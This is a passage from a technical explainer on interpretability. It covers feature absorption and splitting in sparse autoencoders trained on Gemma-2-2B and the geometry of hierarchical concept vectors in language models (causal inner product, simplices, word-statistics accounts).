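To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, where it is clear which words belong to each category. Their prompts gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, several words with their first letters and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new words. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

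For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe and measured how well it identified tokens starting with that letter. Precision is the share of the latent's active tokens that start with the letter. Recall is the share of tokens starting with the letter that activate the latent. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect classifier. No SAE did as well as the probes. Sparse SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall.

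In one SAE for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, the "starts with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

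Ablation showed that the model relied on this latent. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they took the probe direction out of the "short" latent, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. So the model used only the S component of the latent to name the letter.

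The information was therefore present both in the model and in the SAE's reconstruction, but someone who monitored only the S latent would conclude that the model had not represented the fact that "short" starts with S. There was also no indication from the S latent of which words it would miss. Chanin and colleagues point out that such misses matter most when people need a latent to catch every instance of something, such as bias or deceptive behaviour.

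They also tried to make the model name a different letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs in layers 7–9, this had a substantial effect on average, but it changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce such failures, because switching off the S latent does nothing on a word where it is already inactive.

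### How to measure splitting and absorption

A letter's latent may miss a word because of absorption, or because the letter has split into several recognisable latents. To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which trains a linear probe on only the $k$ most useful latents. They increased $k$ from 1 to 15 and counted a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

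In one SAE, a second latent for the letter L raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. The two useful latents were for lower-case "l" and capital "L". For the letter N, extra latents made almost no difference. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

The absorption metric starts from the result of this test:

1. Find the latents into which the letter has split, or the single latent if it has not.
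2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the probe still identifies the letter.
3. Estimate by ablation which latent contributes most to the model's answer on each of these tokens.
4. Count the token as absorbed if that latent has a cosine of more than 0.025 with the probe and its effect is larger than the next latent's by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe identifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones.

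They consider the metric an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents absorb the letter together or where the main latent is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating at the original word has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, extended the metric to cover partial absorption and several absorbing latents. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that SAEBench's "absorption fraction" detects when a parent latent is active but weaker than it should be.

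*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for 36 SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It replaces the ablation step with a measure of how much of the letter's direction each latent contributes. Among SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest latents (top-k SAEs), those with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20–40 had average rates of 22–32%. Every top-k SAE with an L0 of 160 or more had an average rate of at most 2.4%. In SAEs that use ReLU and an L1 penalty, the average rate never exceeded 7.8%.

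However, an SAE can have a low absorption rate and still represent the letters badly. In the ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents for a letter were active on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other latent absorbed the rest. An audit of SAE tests, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), left out the absorption metric because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure rather than measure overall quality.

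### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The toy model shows absorption for one set of features, but Dorrell derives a condition that holds for any dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with decoder directions of length 1 and an ideal encoder.

For two latents, the condition concerns what one of them does while the other is inactive. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions, $z$ the activation of one latent and $\bar{z}$ its average over all inputs. Define

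$$u = \frac{z - \bar{z}}{\bar{z}},$$

which is $-1$ when that latent is inactive and larger when it is active. The dictionary can be optimal only if $-\cos\theta$ lies within the range of values that $u$ takes while the other latent is inactive.

Suppose the two latents are for "labrador" and "dog", and let $z$ be the activation of "labrador". When "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so $u$ is always $-1$. The condition then requires $-\cos\theta = -1$, so both latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for a parent and a child that is active only when the parent is.

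A dictionary can avoid the problem by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, which is splitting. It can also keep a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors, which is absorption. Dorrell regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Both make the latents mutually exclusive, which the condition allows.

A related argument suggests that splitting continues as dictionaries grow. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing straight at that input could reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty, as in the calculation for $p + c$. With unlimited latents, a dictionary could have such a latent for every input. Splitting can stop earlier if many inputs lie along the same line from a central point, since one latent can represent them all. In Dorrell's example, the data formed a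 cross in two dimensions, and a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

The strength of the penalty also matters, because adding another latent cannot lower the loss once the remaining error for every input has length at most $\lambda$. This fits Bereska and colleagues' finding that the number of meaningful latents levelled off only when the penalty was strong enough. If Dorrell is right, the point at which splitting stops depends on the penalty and the shape of the data, so the number of latents at that point need not match the number of features in the model.

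Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. About 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, and no pair of them violated the condition on text like the training data. Some pairs did violate it on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code, and these violations tended to involve parents and children. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

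Finding no violations on ordinary text is less striking than it sounds, because although the condition rules out perfect nesting, it can be met when the child is active without its parent on just a few tokens. The theory also leaves out the limits of real encoders, and meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is optimal.

### The same model at different sparsity levels

If sparsity causes absorption, relaxing the sparsity constraint should bring the parent latents back. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared top-k SAEs that each had about 65,000 latents and were trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They treated each letter's main latents as parents, and any other latent as a child if at least half of the tokens it fired on started with that letter.

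| L0 | Chance that the parent is active when a child is | Share of the letter's tokens where only a child is active | Precision of the main parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 160 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 640 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

At an L0 of 40, more than a third of the letter's tokens activated a child latent but no parent latent. At an L0 of 160, the latents looked like a proper hierarchy, with the parent active nearly every time a child was. The language model was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. An SAE at a single sparsity level is therefore weak evidence that a model's concepts are flat or hierarchical.

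But the parents' precision fell from 0.80 to 0.42 as L0 rose, so a higher L0 did not simply restore the missing ones. At an L0 of 160, more than half of the tokens that activated the main latent for a letter started with a different letter. At an L0 of 640, the main latent was active on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters on average, so it was of little use for identifying any one of them. Very broad latents pass the activation coverage test whatever they represent, so some of the apparent nesting may be meaningless.

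Zhang, Lin and colleagues also examined why parent latents fail to activate in top-k SAEs. At an L0 of 20, the encoder gave the parent a positive value on 85–96% of the tokens where only a child was active, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The parent responded to the letter but was not among the 20 largest latents. In SAEs with an L0 of 80 or more, the parent usually ranked far below the cut-off on such tokens, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900, so keeping a few more latents in the same SAE would not have made it active.

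### Absorbing latents are often not children

The derivation assumes that the absorbing latent represents a child of the concept it absorbs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this assumption is often wrong. In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the S latent missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent represented the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "RestController" and "estanding", and only 56% of the tokens that activated it started with S.

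Across all the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated absorbing latents did not start with the relevant letter. Many of these latents represented a meaning shared by words in several languages, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor". Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. They also report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents lay inside its parent latent. This is weaker evidence, because absorbing latents are by definition active where the parent is inactive, so they could hardly lie inside it.

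This complicates the account of absorption but doesn't undermine the role of sparsity, because the calculation for properties A and B requires only that they sometimes occur together. It does mean that a researcher cannot recover a hierarchy just by noting which latent absorbs which.

Absorption was also spread across many latents. In the SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Adding a few known exceptions to a parent latent would therefore correct for only part of the absorption.

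### When a split is harmless or useful

Chanin and colleagues do not regard all splitting as a problem. The latents for "l" and "L" are easy to find and together cover the letter, and some researchers may prefer having two. Absorption is worse because a latent that otherwise looks reliable fails to activate on some inputs it should cover.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a way to decide when a split is worthwhile. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors to someone else and prefer the dictionary that needs the fewest bits. For a latent that is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, sending whether it is active takes on average

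$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Take properties A and B again, each present on 10% of inputs. Separate latents for A and B need $2H(0.1) \approx 0.94$ bits. If the properties are independent, the three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" need about 0.95 bits, so splitting is slightly worse even though it lowers L0. If the properties occur together on 8% of inputs, the three latents need only about 0.69 bits. By this standard, a combination deserves its own latent if it is common enough compared with its parts.

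A test of the approach on images of handwritten digits compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and the least sparse had latents for small fragments. An SAE with intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

By the same standard, a true hierarchy is better than absorption. A code can first send whether the input is an animal and, only if it is, whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", although L0 is higher. The saving can be very small. If animals appear in 10% of inputs and birds in 2%, the hierarchy takes about 0.541 bits per input and the separate latents take about 0.544. Several groups have designed SAEs that keep parent latents active, such as the tree-shaped dictionary of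 Cao and colleagues.

Describing activations in fewer bits does not guarantee that each latent matches something the model uses. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts undesirable because they take up space in the dictionary without explaining more. But if each latent has its own effect on the model's next-token predictions, as Bricken and colleagues reported, merging them would hide differences in what the model does.

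### What the argument leaves open about the model

The toy model and the L1 calculation both assume separate features for the parent and the child, and show that an SAE would hide them. They don't show that language models have such features. An SAE might learn the same dictionary from a model with a dedicated feature for each combination. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, but by the same reasoning it isn't evidence for hierarchies either.

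The "short" experiment does provide evidence about the model, because it combines a probe with ablation. Gemma-2-2B used the S direction on a word where the S latent did not activate, so the general property was present in the model even though the SAE did not show it. But first letters are an unusually favourable case, because they are easy to read from the activation vectors and the prompt explicitly requires them. The experiment does not show that the model uses an "animal" direction in the same way when it processes "dog".

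Latents also miss some words because of the model itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that latents for words starting with B often missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". Other latents had absorbed only one of the 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly but the B latents missed. The researchers attribute the other 83 misses to the model, which represents the first letter of these words only weakly.

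## The view that a specific concept is its general concept plus an orthogonal difference

An SAE's "animal" latent can fail to activate on dogs even if the model represents a dog as an animal, so latents are unreliable evidence of how the model relates the two concepts. Park and colleagues instead used the model's next-token probabilities to define what it means for a vector to represent "animal", and then derived the angles between such vectors. On their account, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a difference orthogonal to it, and the same holds at every step down the hierarchy.

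### The output layer

The theory concerns the last step of a language model's computation. After the final layer, the model has one vector for the text so far, the context vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a fixed output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 of these, each with 2,048 numbers. The score of a token, or its logit, is the dot product of the two vectors, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

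$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')\big)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)\big).$$

Steering the model by adding a vector $v$ to $\lambda(x)$ changes the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_0$ by $v\cdot(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0))$, whatever the text. The odds between the two words stay the same exactly when this dot product is zero.

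### The causal inner product

That zero does not imply a right angle, because the model's probabilities do not determine the angles between output vectors. For example, the output vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate of every output vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector leaves every logit, and therefore every probability, unchanged. But the two output vectors become $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.6.

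*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of the coordinates, not of the model. It also points out that steering vectors and probes change in different ways when the coordinates change, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Comparing them therefore requires choosing an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles.

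Park and colleagues use the causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch introduced in an earlier paper. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. For example, the sex of a person and the language of the text are causally separable, because a model can write "king", "queen" or the French word for either. A causal inner product makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

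They estimate it by whitening the output vectors:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big),$$

where the mean and covariance are taken over the whole vocabulary. Afterwards the output vectors vary equally in every direction. The context vectors undergo the opposite change, so the model's probabilities stay the same, and ordinary dot products and angles in the new coordinates stand in for the causal inner product. The right angles between separable concepts are thus a requirement that Park and colleagues place on the inner product. Those between general and specific concepts are what they set out to derive.

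### What steering towards "animal" should leave alone

Let $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ be a vector that represents "animal". Park and colleagues require that adding it to any context vector, at any positive strength, makes animal words more probable. The addition must not affect concepts causally separable from "animal", such as the language of the text, or change the odds between concepts that fall under "animal", such as mammals and birds. A vector that raised the odds of mammals relative to birds would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

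This last requirement applies even to single words. "Dog" against "cat" is a contrast within "animal", so steering towards "animal" must leave their odds alone:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot\big(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat})\big) = 0.$$

Both words must therefore have the same projection on the "animal" direction. In this sense a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. By the same argument, all words that are not animals share a single projection as well. Steering has to favour "dog" over "sandwich", so the animal words' projection must be higher, by some amount $b$. If the origin is placed so that non-animals project to zero, the unit vector $u$ in the animal direction satisfies

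$$u\cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This result gives the concept "animal" a length. Previously it had only a direction, because any positive multiple of a steering vector steers the same way. Park and colleagues set the length of $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to $b$, the gap between animals and everything else. Lengths matter because the theory subtracts one concept from another, and the direction of "bird minus mammal" depends on the length of each vector. With these lengths, the difference is itself a steering vector that steers from mammals to birds.

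Park and colleagues expect a trained model to meet these conditions only approximately. Animal words should scatter around $b$ and other words around zero, and the scatter should be small compared with $b$.

### Four right angles

If vectors of this kind exist, they must satisfy four relations. The symbol $\perp$ means "at right angles to".

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| $\ell_w \perp \ell_z - \ell_w$, where $z$ falls under $w$ | animal $\perp$ (mammal − animal) |
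| $\ell_w \perp \ell_{z_1} - \ell_{z_0}$, where $z_0$ and $z_1$ both fall under $w$ | animal $\perp$ (bird − mammal) |
| $\ell_{w_1} - \ell_{w_0} \perp \ell_{z_1} - \ell_{z_0}$, where $z_0$ and $z_1$ both fall under $w_1$ | (animal − plant) $\perp$ (bird − mammal) |
| $\ell_{w_1} - \ell_{w_0} \perp \ell_{w_2} - \ell_{w_1}$, where $w_2$ falls under $w_1$ and $w_1$ under $w_0$ | (mammal − animal) $\perp$ (dog − mammal) |

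The proof that "animal" is at right angles to "mammal minus animal" treats the difference as a steering vector that replaces other animals with mammals. Both groups are animals, so steering towards "animal" must not affect this replacement. Under the causal inner product, this lack of effect means that the two vectors are at right angles. The same argument shows that "animal" is at right angles to "bird minus animal". Subtracting one difference from the other then shows that "animal" is also at right angles to "bird minus mammal".

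The relation between successive steps follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Because "animal" is at right angles to "mammal minus animal",

$$\|\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2 = \|\ell_{\text{mammal}}\|^2 - \|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2.$$

The same holds for the step from mammal to dog and for the direct step from animal to dog. The squared lengths of the two short steps add up to the squared length of the direct one, so the short steps are perpendicular.

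The dog and wolf from the earlier example show what the first relation means. Call the three orthogonal parts of "dog" $a$ (animal), $k$ (canine) and $d$ (dog-specific). The full concept "canine" is $a + k$, and

$$\text{canine}\cdot(\text{dog}-\text{canine}) = (a+k)\cdot d = 0.$$

The same calculation works for the wolf, whose specific part is $s$. If the model's "canine" vector were instead $a + k + 0.2d$, leaning slightly towards dogs, its dot product with "dog minus canine" would be $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so the two would not be orthogonal. Its dot product with "dog minus wolf", or $d - s$, would be 0.2, and steering towards "canine" would make dogs more likely relative to wolves.

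The first relation also predicts how similar a parent and child should be. It implies that $\ell_w\cdot\ell_z = \|\ell_w\|^2$, and therefore

$$\cos(\ell_w, \ell_z) = \frac{\|\ell_w\|}{\|\ell_z\|}.$$

A specific concept has a longer vector than its general concept, and the cosine between the two vectors is the general one's length divided by the specific one's. For "canine" and "dog" in the example, the cosine is $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.82$.

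### Why categories form simplices

In a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish, each member has its own vector. Park and colleagues prove that these vectors form the corners of a simplex if the model can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners: a line segment for two, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

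If the vectors for mammals, birds and fish lay on one line, the model could not make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. A direction that keeps those odds fixed would have to be at right angles to the line, so it would also have no effect on the odds of fish against either of them. If the vectors form a triangle, the direction towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side raises the odds of fish and keeps the odds between mammals and birds fixed. The same argument applies to any number of alternatives, so each vector must lie outside the plane or higher-dimensional space that contains the others. The sides need not have equal lengths.

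Together with the four relations, this describes the whole hierarchy. The triangle formed by "mammal", "bird" and "fish" is at right angles to "animal". "Mammal" can have its own simplex of narrower categories, in additional dimensions at right angles to those of the broader categories.

Park and colleagues illustrated this with animal words in Gemma-2B. WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "invertebrate", so they had ChatGPT-4 generate word lists for six classes that are more familiar, and checked the lists by hand. The words for mammals, birds and fish clustered around the three corners of a triangle, and the vector for "animal" was at right angles to it. The clustering is stronger evidence than the triangle, because the theory requires every word in a class to have the same projection, whereas almost any three vectors in 2,048 dimensions form a triangle.

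### Projections of held-out words

The main tests used the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. For each one, Park and colleagues needed a direction that separates the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary and gives them all nearly the same projection. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups:

$$\tilde{g}_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]}{\big\|\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]\big\|}, \qquad \ell_w = \big(\tilde{g}_w\cdot\mathbb{E}[g_w]\big)\,\tilde{g}_w.$$

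Here $g_w$ is the whitened vector of a word drawn at random from the concept's list, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, used when a matrix has no inverse. The method starts from the average of the concept's words and gives less weight to directions in which those words differ. The length of the resulting vector is the words' average projection onto its direction. Some lists have only about 50 words, far fewer than the 2,048 dimensions, so estimating the covariance requires a method designed for small samples. The plain average was a worse choice because the words' projections onto it varied more.

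Park and colleagues fitted each concept's vector on 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory predicts that the result, divided by the squared length of the vector, is 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that don't. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most noun concepts, and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out values fell to about 0. So the vectors capture something that held-out words of the same category share. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in the larger Llama 3 8B.

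They then measured the angle between each parent and the difference between child and parent. The cosine was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as the first relation predicts. It was not close to 0 when they centred the output vectors without whitening them, so the finding depends on the inner product. High-dimensional spaces and overlapping word lists can also produce right angles without any semantic structure, and Nava and Wyart found the same pattern in vectors built only from word co-occurrence.

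### What the intervention table measures

The theory defines a concept by what steering does, so Park and colleagues also calculated its effects. They took the vector for a parent contrast, such as plant versus animal, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the context vector. They then compared how much the log-odds changed for pairs of words from the parent contrast and for pairs from a contrast lower in the hierarchy.

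| Vector added | Mean change in its own log-odds | Lower contrast | Mean change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over pairs of words. A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the average odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change. But the odds for individual reptile and mammal pairs vary, and a change of one standard deviation, 1.22, multiplies or divides them by about 3.4. The exact theory predicts no change for any of these pairs, so the model satisfies it only approximately.

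The table is another measurement of the geometry, not a test of the model's behaviour. It shows what steering at the last layer would do to the odds between two words. The change in log-odds is $\ell\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$, which doesn't depend on the text, so Park and colleagues could calculate every entry from the output vectors without running the model on any text. They had also estimated the steering vectors from the full word lists, including the words in the table.

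The odds between two words can stay the same while their probabilities change greatly. Suppose the next token is "horse" with probability 2%, "eagle" with 1%, "oak" with 7% and "the" with 90%. Steering towards "animal" might multiply the odds of each animal word against the other words by 100. "Horse" then rises to about 50% and "eagle" to about 25%, so the odds between them are still two to one, while "the" falls to about 23%.

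For this reason, Park, Nief and colleagues measured changes in probability directly in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026). They steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to their third-person forms on a sentence that ended "to build and". Adding the direction to the context vector eventually made words like "maintains" more likely than "maintain", but before that it moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to".

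Their alternative, dual steering, averages the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. It adds the direction to this average and then looks for a context vector that produces the new average. They prove that, for a given reading on a linear probe for the target concept, this changes the next-token distribution as little as possible. In their experiments, it also changed the probabilities of unrelated words less.

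Whitening uses one covariance matrix for every text, while dual steering uses one that depends on what the model is about to predict. Park, Nief and colleagues conclude that a flat geometry, in which straight lines mean the same thing everywhere, is not enough to capture how these vectors encode meaning. This limits what we can infer about the model's behaviour from whitened vectors. But their tests on language models covered contrasts such as verb forms and English versus French, so nobody yet knows how well steering towards "animal" preserves the balance of mammals and birds in the model's predictions.

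### Steering a parent and watching its ancestors

Sakata and colleagues came closer to a behavioural test of a hierarchy, using the inner layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They changed only the direct parent of a place, then asked the model about the place's higher ancestors. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should also place Tokyo in Western Europe and Europe. If the edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia. The orthogonal view predicts both results, because the vector for "France" would contain the vector for "Europe", while "China minus Japan" would be orthogonal to "Asia".

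When all three ancestors were supposed to change, the new country scored above the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. With a simpler method, which averaged the vectors of places with the same parent, the figures were 12%, 28% and 35%. The country vector therefore contains information about the continent, and that information affected the answers more reliably than the information about the country itself.

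When only the country was supposed to change, the region and continent each stayed in first place 85% of the time. This result is less impressive because an edit that does nothing would also preserve them. The averaging method kept them in 87% of cases but changed the country in only 29%, compared with 42% for the main method. These hierarchies also include "is part of" relations, which the theory does not cover. Sakata and colleagues did not test for right angles.

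### The same angles in inner layers

Park and colleagues state that their method works only for the final layer. There, the softmax connects activation vectors to words, and whitening the output vectors gives a justified choice of inner product. Activation vectors in the middle of the model affect the output only through later layers, so there is no equally direct way to decide which angles matter. Yao and colleagues add that whether angles are meaningful can depend on where in a layer they are measured. Attention compares tokens using query and key vectors, and many changes to the coordinates of these vectors cancel out and leave the model's function unchanged, so angles there are not properties of the model. The same changes do not affect the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer.

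Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for the pattern in inner layers anyway. They studied 19 language models and 25 vision models, representing each concept by the average vector of its members. After reducing the vectors to 500 dimensions and whitening them with the covariance of the activations, they compared child concepts with their parents in WordNet and, as a control, with random unrelated concepts.

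| Cosine between | Reference is the parent | Reference is a random concept |
|---|---|---|
| child and reference | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| (child − reference) and reference | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| (child − reference) and (sibling − reference) | −0.30 | 0.73 |

The value of −0.71 is expected for two unrelated vectors. If $c$ and $r$ have length 1 and are at right angles, then $(c-r)\cdot r = -1$ and $c-r$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a cosine of $-1/\sqrt{2}$. So not every pair of concepts gives a cosine near 0. When the difference is at right angles to the parent, a parent-child cosine of 0.72 implies that the parent accounts for about half of the child's squared length, since $0.72^2 \approx 0.52$.

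Shang and colleagues found the same signs and rough sizes at every layer they examined. They also found that, after a rotation to align the coordinates of two language models, differences between concepts, such as "dog minus cat", had an average cosine of 0.91 between the models, compared with 0.36 for the concepts' own vectors. Differences between concepts therefore seem to be more stable across models than the positions of the concepts.

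However, the theory does not predict the negative cosine between siblings, and in the dog and wolf example the corresponding value is 0. Averaging might explain the negative cosine. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the differences from parent to child add up to zero, so on average they must point away from each other. For four evenly spaced children, the cosine would be −0.33. The random control does not rule this out, because a random concept shares no members with the child. The study also did not steer any of the models along these differences.

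Mathematical concepts gave a different result. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) studied structures such as groups and rings, whose definitions determine which concept contains which. Gangloff applied the estimator of Park and colleagues to the inner layers of two DeepSeek reasoning models, using texts about each concept instead of single words. The theory requires a cosine of 0 between the parent and the difference from parent to child. The measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for unrelated concepts. The vectors for a parent and its child were therefore nearly as unrelated as those for two random concepts.

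Simpler vectors, built from average activations, showed some overlap. Texts about a child concept scored 0.72–0.85 on the parent's vector, on a scale where the parent's own texts score 1. If the child were its parent plus an orthogonal difference, its texts would also score 1. On the grandparent's vector, they scored 0.52–0.59. Among concepts at least three steps apart, texts scored no higher on an ancestor than on an unrelated concept at the same distance. So these vectors reflected how close two concepts were, but not which one contained the other.

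The models did have this information. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones, and tested it on structures left out of its training. The hardest cases were near misses, such as the claim that the symmetric group $S_3$ is an abelian group, when it is a group but not abelian. The probe scored about 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

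The failure may therefore come from how the vectors were built. Shang and colleagues averaged over members of a category, while Gangloff averaged over texts about a concept, using the activation at each text's last token, which may have little to do with the concept. Whichever explanation is right, the orthogonal pattern in inner layers depends on how researchers turn a concept into a vector, and no theorem yet establishes which method is correct.

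### Storing the differences in a dictionary

Park and colleagues suggest that an SAE's dictionary should store "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal", rather than the separate latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" that researchers often hope to find. If the theory is right, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the "animal" vector, so all three point in similar directions and are hard to separate. The differences are at right angles to "animal" and are just as easy to interpret. They need not be at right angles to each other, since the theorem does not cover two differences from the same parent.

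In such a dictionary, a dog activates one latent for each level: one for "animal", one for the difference that makes it a canine, and one for the difference that makes it a dog. This is the six-latent dictionary from the earlier example, which the L1 penalty discourages. To store the differences, a designer therefore has to change the training objective or build the levels into the dictionary.

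## The view that the hierarchy is inherited from word statistics

Park and colleagues derive right angles from what steering towards "animal" should do, whereas Nava and Wyart start from the text that models learn from. They observe that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in writing, and prove that this is enough to arrange word vectors like a taxonomy. The proof doesn't depend on how a model uses the vectors, so it applies equally to word2vec, a much simpler method from 2013 that gives each word one vector, learned from the words that appear near it.

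### A matrix of word pairs

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of words $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ be the overall share of word $i$. If writers placed words at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix records how far each pair departs from this:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}.$$

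An entry of $M^\star$ is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. An older measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$. The two measures are nearly equal when this ratio is close to 1, but the logarithm falls to minus infinity for words that never occur together, while the entries of $M^\star$ stay between −2 and 2.

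The link to word2vec comes from Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation they could solve exactly. With suitable weights on the word pairs, training then amounts to choosing word vectors whose dot products match $M^\star$ as closely as possible. Trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the approximate version learned much the same features as word2vec and did about as well on standard tests.

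In the solution, each eigenvector of $M^\star$ gives one axis of the space of word vectors. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by $M^\star$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. Word $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,\phi_{ik}$ on axis $k$, where $\phi_{ik}$ is the word's entry in eigenvector $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. A space with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ axes with the largest eigenvalues.

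### Four words

Nava and Wyart assume that $M^\star_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between two words in the tree, counted in steps up and down. Suppose that it starts at 1 for a word with itself and halves with every step. Flower and tree are both children of "plant", two steps apart, so their entry is 0.25. The same goes for bird and fish under "animal". A plant and an animal are four steps apart, which gives 0.0625:

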